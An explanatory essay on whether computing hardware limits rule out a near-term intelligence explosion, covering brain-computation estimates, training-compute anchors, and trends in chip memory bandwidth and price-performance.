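# Is a near-term intelligence explosion plausible on today's computing hardware?

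## The question and the argument from hardware

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI systems, each round faster than the last, until they far exceed human capabilities. For decades the idea was discussed mostly in science fiction and by a few mathematicians and computer scientists, but it is now a practical question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes a startup, Recursive, whose stated business is self-improving AI.

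AI runs on chips, which need memory, networks, data centres and electricity, and factories have to make all of the equipment. Some sceptics argue that this hardware substrate cannot support an intelligence explosion any time soon, however clever the software. The question is whether they are right about the near term, meaning the years up to the end of 2030.

### What would count as an explosion

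The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

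The argument assumes that the redesigning will repeat. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that this is necessary for an explosion, since one redesign gives only one better machine. But repetition alone is not enough. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), the AI researcher Toby Walsh gave a simple case of a machine that improves itself forever but gains little. Suppose the first redesign raises its intelligence from 1 to 1.5, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. Its intelligence then rises to 1.75 and 1.875, but never passes 2.

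In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in economic terms, arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or some input to research runs short. They also distinguish several things that are often called "recursive self-improvement". The weakest is a feedback loop, in which a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow. Most technologies have such loops; engineers use computers to design computers, for example. AI research becomes automatable when AI can, on its own, make technical improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Companies might still employ human researchers after that, because new methods spread slowly or because regulators require it.

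Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition, in which AI progress keeps speeding up while human labour and computing hardware stay constant. Suppose a company with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips doubles the efficiency of its algorithms in eight months. If every later doubling also takes eight months, efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate. If the doublings instead take 8 months, then 6, then 4.5, each three-quarters as long as the one before, progress is accelerating by itself. This acceleration need not last forever, since the conditions behind it can change.

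If that shrinking series continues without end, the times add up to only 32 months, and efficiency doubles infinitely often within them. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for this extreme, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. No finite stock of chips can do infinite work, so the sceptics would be right under that definition, taken literally. Most writers mean something looser. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes years of advances squeezed into months or less. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good wrote that by "explosive" he meant far faster than anything that had happened before in any science. The looser sense is the one worth arguing about. An explosion in that sense could also draw on a growing supply of hardware, so acceleration on fixed hardware is only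 one way to get there.

"The singularity" is a wider and vaguer term. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and existing models of the future stop working. He counted AI, enhanced human brains and "awakened" computer networks among the possible causes. Walsh uses the word more narrowly, to mean that a machine redesigns itself and its intelligence then grows exponentially. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a forecast he based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

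### Where the computation goes

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input by multiplication and addition. Training sets the parameters. For a language model, the computer has the network predict each next word in a huge body of text, and after each batch it adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made those predictions more accurate. Further training turns this text predictor into a useful assistant or agent. Running the finished model, called inference, does not change the parameters. The network answers a request one piece at a time, with a new pass of arithmetic for each piece.

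The unit of this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one multiplication, addition or similar step on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Each parameter typically takes part in one multiplication and one addition per piece of text, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion FLOP to produce one piece. FLOP/s measures a machine's speed in operations per second.

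AI researchers call the available computation "compute", and an AI company uses it in three ways. Training compute goes into the final model. Experimental compute goes into trials that test research ideas. Inference compute runs the models, whether for customers or for the company's own research. With a fixed stock of chips, these uses compete. A thousand automated researchers would need inference compute to run, and each of their experiments would also need experimental compute.

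Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, trace AI progress both to more computing power and to better software, which includes everything from the structure of the network to the choice of training data. The usual measure of software progress is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700, as measured by how well a model predicts text. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months.

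Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company has ten times as many chips and its algorithms are ten times as efficient, it has a hundred times the effective compute. Much of the dispute over hardware is about how far more efficient algorithms can substitute for more training compute.

### The five premises

The hardware argument is a composite, since sceptics have put forward its parts at different times and for different purposes. In full it runs:

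1. Machines able to take over AI research need more computation than we have, or another kind of computation.
2. Chips can hardly improve further.
3. The supply of chips and electricity cannot keep growing as it has.
4. Better software cannot make up for the missing hardware.
5. Neither AI-designed hardware nor quantum computing will lift the limits in time.

Therefore no intelligence explosion is near.

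Premise 1 usually rests on a comparison with the brain, like the one Good made in 1965. He estimated that the human cerebral cortex has about five billion neurons working in parallel, and concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", unlike any computer of his day. He allowed, though, that reliable electronic parts might make this unnecessary. Estimates of the gap between computers and the brain have varied widely. At a 1992 workshop Vinge describes, one minority placed the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while most participants expected hardware to catch up in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. If so, Vinge wrote, the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion.

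According to premises 2 and 3, the shortfall will not close. Total computing power is the power of each chip multiplied by the number of chips that people can build and supply with electricity. If chips stop improving, total computing power can grow only by adding more chips, and that growth will slow if factories and power stations cannot keep pace. Even Cunningham and colleagues, whose model leaves room for self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, list electricity, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on compute.

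Defenders of premise 4 have to account for numbers like that factor of 700. They can argue either that software is near a ceiling, so the past gains will not continue, or that the gains always depended on hardware, because researchers needed more and more compute to find and apply them. Eth and Davidson reject the premise. They think AI systems that can do all of AI research could plausibly set off a "software intelligence explosion" on a constant stock of hardware.

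Premise 5 rules out the remaining ways around the argument. Capable AI might design better chips or speed up the factories, but the sceptic answers that people would still need years to manufacture, test and install the new chips in quantity. Another possibility is a new physical basis for computing. Crooked Timber's *Singularity review repost* (2012) relates that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expected computing based on quantum effects to continue the trend of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, for most of this century. A defender of premise 5 can grant that quantum computers will one day be useful, because the premise requires only that they will not, by 2030, supply what AI research lacks.

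### Two claims in one argument

The five premises support two different claims, and people often slide from one to the other.

Premises 1 to 3 make up the level claim, that present hardware is too weak for machines that could take over AI research and that this shortfall will last. Premises 4 and 5 make up the speed claim, that hardware limits would keep progress from accelerating even if such machines existed. The machines could write better software for existing chips, which would not be enough according to premise 4, or help create better hardware, which would come too late according to premise 5.

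Refuting one claim does not refute the other. If a company in 2028 has a model that does everything its human researchers do, running on ordinary chips, the level claim is false. Yet progress might be no faster than before if ten thousand copies of the model have to wait for the same chips to test their ideas. Similarly, if automated researchers would improve their own software at an ever quicker pace, the speed claim is false. But there would still be no explosion by 2030 if the first such researcher needs a thousand times more compute than the world will have by then.

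Either claim, if true, would rule out a near-term explosion, so anyone who expects one has to refute both. Even refuting both would not show that an explosion will happen. Cunningham and colleagues point to obstacles unrelated to chips, including a lack of good data, a continuing need for human judgement, and political or regulatory constraints.

Some premises bear on both the level claim and the speed claim. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so if premise 4 fails badly, the level claim weakens too. Premises 2 and 3 also give the speed claim some support, because a fast-growing supply of chips might sustain the process even if software improvements alone could not.

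### From neuron counts to "computation is physical"

I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, had doubts about hardware from the start. In 1962 he guessed that the decisive machine would arrive in 1978 at a very high cost, which he estimated from the number of neurons in the cortex. By 1965 he was suggesting that a simulated brain would cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and he doubted that anyone would pay that much before seeing the machine work.

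Vinge was confident in 1993, but he also described how he might be wrong, and his scenario contains both claims in brief. If neurons are as powerful as the pessimists at the workshop supposed, computers might never match the brain. Hardware would then stop improving in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, and the runaway would never begin.

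Debate over the hardware question subsided for a while. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil recalled much controversy three years earlier over whether computers would ever have the capacity to emulate a brain. He said that far fewer people now doubted it, and that the remaining issue was software.

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves criticised Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity around 2045 in a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen argued that human-level AI would need software as well as fast computers, and that the software would require either a deep understanding of the brain or a breakthrough in AI that he saw no sign of. He and Greaves described a "complexity brake", in which each further advance takes more specialised knowledge as scientists learn more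 about a natural system. Allen thought the missing ingredient was knowledge, though people often cite him alongside the hardware sceptics.

Walsh comes closer to the speed claim. He predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but expected no runaway, so he rejected the level claim, at least over that span. Most of his reasons are not about hardware either. Besides diminishing returns, he argued that skill at a task differs from skill at improving one's own learning, and that some problems grow harder faster than any exponential increase in computing power can match. He also listed physical limits, but did not claim that they lie close to human intelligence.

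Tim Dettmers, who researches how to make AI models run efficiently on real chips, made the full hardware case, including both claims, in his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) He starts from the premise that "computation is physical". Data has to move across a chip, and moving it takes more resources than doing the arithmetic. He argues that steady progress in AI therefore takes exponentially growing resources, and that better chips no longer make up for that growth. He expected AI scaling to continue for "maybe one, maybe two more years". He thinks a superintelligence would face the same limits, because it could not improve much on current network designs or speed up the development and manufacture of memory chips.

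Dettmers defines AGI to include physical work, and part of his case against it concerns the cost of collecting data for robots. But a machine could do AI research without doing physical work. He could therefore be right about AGI as he defines it even if the level claim, which concerns only machines able to take over AI research, is false. Testing that claim requires a separate estimate of how much computation such a machine would need.

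## How much computation human-level intelligence needs

The human brain is the only known system that can do everything an AI researcher does, so estimates of how much computation this work takes usually start with how many FLOP/s a computer would need to match a brain. If the answer is far beyond existing computers, premise 1 of the hardware argument looks strong. Published estimates differ by a factor of at least a hundred million, mostly because people disagree about how much of the brain's biology a computer would have to reproduce.

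### Counting signals between neurons

A neuron receives signals from other neurons, mostly through branching fibres called dendrites. If the signals push its voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires, sending an electrical pulse called a spike down another fibre to its contacts with other cells, called synapses. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire.

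The most direct estimate multiplies the number of spikes that reach synapses each second by the computation needed to model each spike's effect. This is the method Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, trusts most. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ (a hundred billion) neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith assumes an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second. The simplest model of a spike's effect takes about one FLOP. Allowing up to 100 FLOP for possible complications gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain.

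*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), a shorter companion piece by Carlsmith, explains why he thinks the range covers the many brain processes other than spikes. A process inside a cell can matter to a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest of what happens in the cell. Other kinds of signalling, such as diffusing chemicals and local electric fields, are mostly slower, less precise or less common than spikes, so he expects them to add little to the total even where they matter. He calls this a best guess, and several of the more than 30 experts he consulted disagreed with parts of it.

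A second method scales up from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, instead of counting synapses. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He wrote that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have this power in the 2020s.

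Estimating the brain's computation by scaling up from the retina is less reliable than the simple arithmetic suggests. Carlsmith points out that the retina does more than detect edges and motion; it also anticipates movement, for example, and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully use roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain, but nobody has shown that the retina's work requires networks that large. Carlsmith also made an estimate from the visual cortex by comparing it with a network that classifies images. His results ranged from 10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, depending on percentages he calls "very made-up".

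In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom consider the harder goal of making a working copy of a particular brain by scanning it and simulating its parts. They list eleven levels of detail for such an emulation, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll, most participants at their workshop thought the right level was 4, 5 or 6. Level 4 includes spikes and the changing state of synapses. Level 5 adds ion channels and voltages across the cell membrane, and level 6 adds the concentrations of the cell's chemicals. AI Impacts gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for these levels as 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

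Simulating the brain at each finer level of detail takes at least a thousand times more computation, so the total depends heavily on how much detail is needed. A simulation can leave out the detail below a given level if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call "scale separation" there, meaning that the larger pattern does not depend on the finer detail. A computer chip has this property, since one can predict what a program will do without tracking the electrons. Nobody knows whether the brain has it or, if so, at which level.

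Neuroscience cannot yet establish how much computation human-level intelligence needs. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith reports that, as of 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. He noticed that experts tended to start from different assumptions. Some took simple models that had worked and asked for evidence that more detail was necessary, while others assumed that all the detail mattered until someone proved otherwise. With so little evidence, much of the answer depends on which assumption an expert starts from.

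Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent.

### Dettmers's estimate and Byrnes's reply

Dettmers (2015) arrived at that extreme figure of 10²¹ in a blog post written ten years before his essay on AGI. He objected that counting spikes leaves out computation inside the neuron. Dendrites can produce their own spikes, which amplify signals in neighbouring branches, and he argued that this makes a single neuron comparable to a small neural network for recognising images. He called his total a lower bound because it left out protein signalling, changes in gene activity and the brain's non-neuronal cells. Based on this estimate, he expected supercomputers to match the brain in 2037 at the earliest, and more realistically after 2080.

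The neuroscience researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, takes the calculation apart. In words, it is:

86 billion neurons × 200 time steps per second × (10,000 synapses × 5 time steps) × (250 dendritic branches × 5 time steps) ≈ 1.075 × 10²¹

Byrnes objects to multiplying synapses by branches. The formula counts a separate operation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, although most synapses are nowhere near most branches. If a signal from one dendrite affects another, a simulation can add up the activity on the first dendrite and then pass on the total. The work then grows with the number of synapses plus the number of branches. For one neuron, that is 10,250 items instead of 2.5 million pairings, or about 240 times fewer.

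Byrnes makes a similar objection to the formula's two factors of five, which come from combining each of the last five moments at the synapse with each of the last five at the branch, 25 combinations in all. A simulation could instead keep a running record of the neuron's state and update it at each step. Finally, most synapses are silent most of the time, which saves roughly another factor of ten. Multiplied together, the savings come to a factor of about 60,000, which Byrnes rounds to 50,000. He warns readers not to divide 10²¹ by that number and call the result his estimate, because he is criticising a calculation and has no figure of his own.

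The criticism seems right to me­thodical readers of the formula for another reason as well.

Dettmers accepted that a method requiring much less computation, which approximates the flow of charge step by step, reproduces the activity of real neurons well enough. He chose the more computationally demanding method because a programmer can train it to store something like memories. His reason for choosing it does not show that the brain's abilities require 10²¹ FLOP/s.

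Some independent evidence does point towards the high figure. ITPro's *The human brain is far more complex than AI researchers imagine* describes an experiment in which researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem needed a neural network of five to eight layers to imitate one simulated neuron. Carlsmith estimates that using a network like that for every neuron could bring the brain to about 10²¹ FLOP/s. But an imitation can take far more computation than the thing it imitates, so the result shows that this way of copying a neuron takes a lot of computation but doesn't rule out ways that take less.

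### From operations to chips

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the reduced numerical precision common in AI, and newer chips are faster. Dividing the estimates by 10¹⁵ gives the number of H100s needed to match one brain, if one instruction in Moravec's figure counts as one FLOP.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Chips |
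| --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith, low end of the spike count | 10¹³ | 0.01 |
| Moravec, scaled from the retina | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Carlsmith, high end of the spike count | 10¹⁷ | 100 |
| Dettmers | 10²¹ | 1,000,000 |

Companies have already installed several million accelerators of this class, so even a million chips is possible. But all the installed chips together would run only a handful of brains at Dettmers's figure, too few to take over AI research, compared with millions at Carlsmith's middle figure. The more detailed emulations would need more chips than are installed, ten million at 10²² FLOP/s and ten billion at 10²⁵.

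These numbers are minimums because they are based on the chip's peak speed and leave out memory. Dettmers complained in 2015 that standard supercomputer rankings had the same fault. Including memory could raise the low estimates a great deal. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 100 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so this would require 1,250 chips, even though one might be enough for the arithmetic. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* identifies memory capacity and the connections between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains. Whether an AI system needs a stored number for every synapse is as uncertain as whether it needs to imitate every spike.

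### Running a brain's worth of computation and training it

All these figures are for running a human-level system that already exists. Creating one with modern AI methods also requires training, which involves running the network an enormous number of times. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. A company could therefore own enough chips to run a human-level system and still be unable to train one.

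In a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Carlsmith's Open Philanthropy colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She used several biological quantities as possible guides. The lowest was the computation a brain does while a person grows up. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest was all the computation done by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, around 10⁴¹ FLOP.

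Cotra placed her main estimates between these. She assumed a neural network about as powerful as the brain and estimated how much computation it would take to train with the methods of 2020. Training would take around 10³⁰ FLOP if the network could learn whether it had done well after acting for a second or so, but could take 10³³ or 10³⁶ FLOP if it had to act for much longer. She weighted the possibilities, combined them with forecasts of cheaper chips, better algorithms and greater spending, and estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

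Two years later she moved that date to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that a system able to automate AI research would be enough. Companies passed the lowest anchor, 10²⁴ FLOP, in the early 2020s without producing a machine that could replace their researchers, so that anchor failed as a prediction. The 10³⁰ estimate remains untested. By 2025 the largest training runs had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency has doubled every nine months since 2020, roughly the rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for matching GPT-2, then 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 2.6×10²⁸ FLOP in 2020, which is about a fortieth of the 10³⁰ estimate.

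The strongest version of premise 1 today is therefore about training. Even this version implies a gap of perhaps a factor of forty, and only if the brain is a good guide to how large a network has to be. Growth in chips and algorithms could close that gap within a few years.

### Whether a machine has to work like a brain

Estimates of the brain's computation can suggest that some amount is sufficient for human-level intelligence, but the sceptic has to show that some amount is necessary. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when you have seen only one other bridge. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need only half as many.

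Dettmers anticipated this objection. Brains use a lot of energy, so he argued that evolution must have heavily optimised them for the energy available, and he thought it naive to expect engineers to do better when they do not understand how the brain learns. He saw some truth in the familiar comparison with aeroplanes, which fly well without flapping their wings, but answered that nobody knows which of the brain's details engineers can safely leave out.

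His point about evolution is good but limited, because evolution optimised brains for survival, with little energy, in a skull that has to pass through a birth canal, and it could never scrap the design and start again. Neurons are also slow and unreliable compared with transistors. Even if a brain makes excellent use of neurons, its design need not be the one that takes the least computation to write software or plan an experiment when run on a chip. Pocket calculators do long division with a tiny fraction of the computation in any brain estimate. AI research is much broader than long division, so this example doesn't show how far such reductions extend, but it does show that the computation a brain uses is not a lower limit on what a task requires.

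Dettmers's forecast also depends on how he defines AGI. In a forum comment about five years after his blog post, he made the stronger claim that AGI would be physically impossible on classical computers. He meant a machine that avoids the silly mistakes a competent person would not make. He said his forecast would be much closer to that of a colleague who disagreed with him if the machine could make such mistakes and only had to solve problems better than people on average. Like human researchers, an automated researcher could make silly mistakes and still be useful, provided that it or someone else caught them.

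### Twenty watts

The brain's great advantage is energy efficiency. It runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100 can draw 700. Over 30 years, a brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours. China's Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer when Dettmers wrote his post, drew 24 megawatts and would have used that much energy in 13 minutes.

In his later comment, Dettmers treats this efficiency as central. He argues that silicon as densely packed with computation as the brain would overheat and couldn't be manufactured anyway. He may well be right, but a machine much less efficient than a brain can still do the same work if it has more space and electricity. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one H100 costs about seven cents an hour. A million of them would need 700 megawatts and cost $70,000 an hour, not counting cooling or the chips themselves. The electricity would cost less than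 a human researcher's wages if matching that researcher took one chip, or even a hundred, but far more if it took a million.

The brain's low energy use also gives a reason to doubt the highest estimates. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer running on 20 watts could do at most about 7×10²¹ FLOP/s, or about 10¹⁹ with today's circuit designs. Dettmers's lower bound is within a factor of seven of the ideal limit, and it omits other processes that he believed would raise it by orders of magnitude. This does not refute him, since the brain need not use operations that resemble FLOP, but it suggests that the higher estimates reflect the difficulty of simulating a brain and are a poor guide to how much useful computation it does.

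### Silicon as the wrong material

Another version of premise 1 holds that intelligence needs a particular physical basis, so no number of ordinary chips would be enough.

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the physicist Roger Penrose gave the best-known argument that human understanding is not computation. He started from the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that, for any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement the rules cannot prove. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so their understanding cannot consist of following such rules, as a computer does. Critics reply that people can see it is true only if they know the rules are consistent, and they have no such guarantee about their own reasoning.

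Penrose then needed a process in the brain that no computer could imitate. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that it happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. In their theory, parts of the microtubules enter a quantum superposition, a combination of several physical states at once. The superposition then collapses through a process that is not part of established physics and that Penrose believes no computer can reproduce.

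Contact with surrounding particles destroys superpositions, an effect called decoherence, and such contact is frequent in the warm, wet brain. In *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions there could last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas neurons take a thousandth of a second or more to fire. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules* (2002), Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied that Tegmark had analysed a different superposition from the one in the theory. Their own calculation gave 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and longer if the material around the microtubules shields them.

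The reply weakens Tegmark's refutation, but much of the theory remains unproven. The longest times depend on the shielding, and a superposition that lasts long enough might still play no part in thinking. A classical computer can simulate ordinary quantum mechanics, however slowly, so in principle it could simulate a brain that used it. Penrose's conclusion therefore also requires the new physics. Although Dettmers is pessimistic about silicon, he does not believe that the brain gains a computational advantage from quantum effects.

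People often cite Penrose and Hameroff's theory in debates about AI, but it is mainly a theory of consciousness, and a machine could solve problems without being conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute report lists behaving and learning as people do, and having experiences, as separate criteria for a successful emulation. They set aside the question of experience. For behaviour and learning, they need to assume only that a computer can reproduce the brain's activity, or that whatever it cannot reproduce makes no difference to behaviour.

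In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the novelist Ramez Naam doubts that a singularity is near and thinks real neurons do far more than simulated ones. But he sees nothing in neuroscience or philosophy that would prevent a mind from running on something other than a brain. AI research needs working code, sound experiments and correct proofs, and producing these requires less than a mind in his sense. AI systems on ordinary chips already write much of the code.

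## Whether chips can still improve

If automating AI research takes more computation than any company has today, better chips could supply some of the difference. Premise 2 of the hardware argument is that they will not, because chips can hardly improve further. Dettmers makes the fullest case for this premise in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, where he claims that GPUs (graphics processing units), the type of accelerator Nvidia sells, "will no longer improve meaningfully".

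### Dettmers's argument

Any computation involves moving data to the arithmetic units and then doing the arithmetic. Dettmers argues that smaller transistors make the arithmetic much more efficient but help less with moving data, because that depends on how far the data has to travel. His example is the cache, a small store of fast memory on the processor. A chip usually has several caches that use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their data has further to travel. He thinks a designer could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but its memory could not supply numbers fast enough to make that speed useful.

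Energy figures support him. The computer architect John Hennessy's Stanford lecture slides, *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), list about 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for multiplying two 16-bit numbers and 1,300 to 2,600 for fetching data from memory outside the chip. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), gives a smaller gap, with about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation and about 80, over 500 times as much, for reading one 16-bit number from memory.

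Dettmers probably exaggerates when he says that memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. Hennessy reports that memory takes up 44% of the area of Google's second-generation AI chip, the TPU v2, and arithmetic 39%. But that chip dates from 2017, and the balance may have shifted since.

From the cost of moving data, Dettmers concludes that ordinary progress in GPUs is over. He says performance per unit of cost peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features designers could add only once:

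- 16-bit numbers, which take half the space of the older 32-bit ones;
- tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time;
- high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor;
- a unit that moves blocks of data without tying up the arithmetic circuits;
- 8-bit numbers, and then 4-bit numbers.

He thinks this list is now exhausted. He concluded from his own research on number formats that further changes would only trade speed against memory. Engineers can still improve the rack, a cabinet of chips linked closely enough to work as one machine, but he expects those gains to end in 2026 or 2027. After that he expects little beyond better HBM and better ways of packaging several chips together.

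### A worked example of the memory limit

Nvidia's 2026 accelerator, Rubin, shows how memory can hold back a fast chip. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* gives its specifications as 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, with 288 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second. Dividing the arithmetic speed by the bandwidth gives

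4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ 22 × 10¹² bytes/s ≈ 182 FLOP per byte.

So the chip must do about 182 operations with every byte it reads, or its arithmetic units will stand idle some of the time.

Suppose the chip runs a language model with 100 billion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, so the model fills 200 gigabytes. The model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and the chip has to read every parameter once to produce each token. Reading them takes about 9 milliseconds, so the model can produce at most 110 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token, 200 billion FLOP, takes only 0.05 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their number would not make the model any faster.

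The usual remedy is batching, in which the chip works on many requests together, reading each parameter once and using it for all of them. With 182 requests in a batch, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Each request still gets 110 tokens per second, so the chip produces about 20,000 tokens per second in total.

Real systems fall short of this because some data belongs to only one request. A model stores results for every earlier token in a conversation in a key-value cache, and rereads them for each new token. In the example, the parameters leave 88 gigabytes free, or under half a gigabyte for each of the 182 requests. A long conversation can need many times that. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), which measured the speed of AI chips on real models, describes the resulting trade-off, in which larger batches produce more text in total but each user gets it more slowly.

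The memory limit is therefore most severe for a single AI system that has to run very fast. It matters less for thousands of copies working in parallel, as automated researchers might, because they could share batches. It also matters less in training, because the network processes many tokens for each read of the parameters.

Faster memory can also improve a chip when its arithmetic speed stays the same. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture-capital firm Wing VC, gives the example of Nvidia's H200, which has the same processor as the older H100 but more and faster memory. The H200 generates text up to 1.9 times as fast on one widely used model.

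Over the long run, memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. *Trends in machine learning hardware*, from the research institute Epoch AI, found that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth about every four. Hennessy's figures for Google's TPUs show the same pattern. Between the second generation and the seventh, 16-bit arithmetic became 50 times faster, while memory bandwidth increased 12 times. The number of operations needed per byte of data to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy rose from 77 to 312.

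But memory bandwidth, which Dettmers considers the scarcest resource, is still improving rapidly. The H100 of 2022 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, and Rubin, four years later, reads 22, or 6.6 times as much. Some of that gain comes from attaching more memory to each chip, which raises the chip's cost.

### Performance per dollar since 2018

The claim about 2018 is easier to check, because Epoch AI has estimated the computing performance buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips since 2023. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so that falling precision doesn't inflate the results. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score.

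On this measure, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar rose by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found a longer-run doubling time of about two and a half years for GPUs in general and two years for those used in machine learning.

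Individual chips show that performance per dollar has improved since 2018. On a scale where the H100 at its 2025 price is 1, the A100 of 2020 is about 0.65. The GB200, the first Blackwell chip in the data, is 1.76, and its successor, the GB300, is 2.33. A dollar spent on the GB300 therefore bought about 3.6 times as much performance as a dollar spent on the A100.

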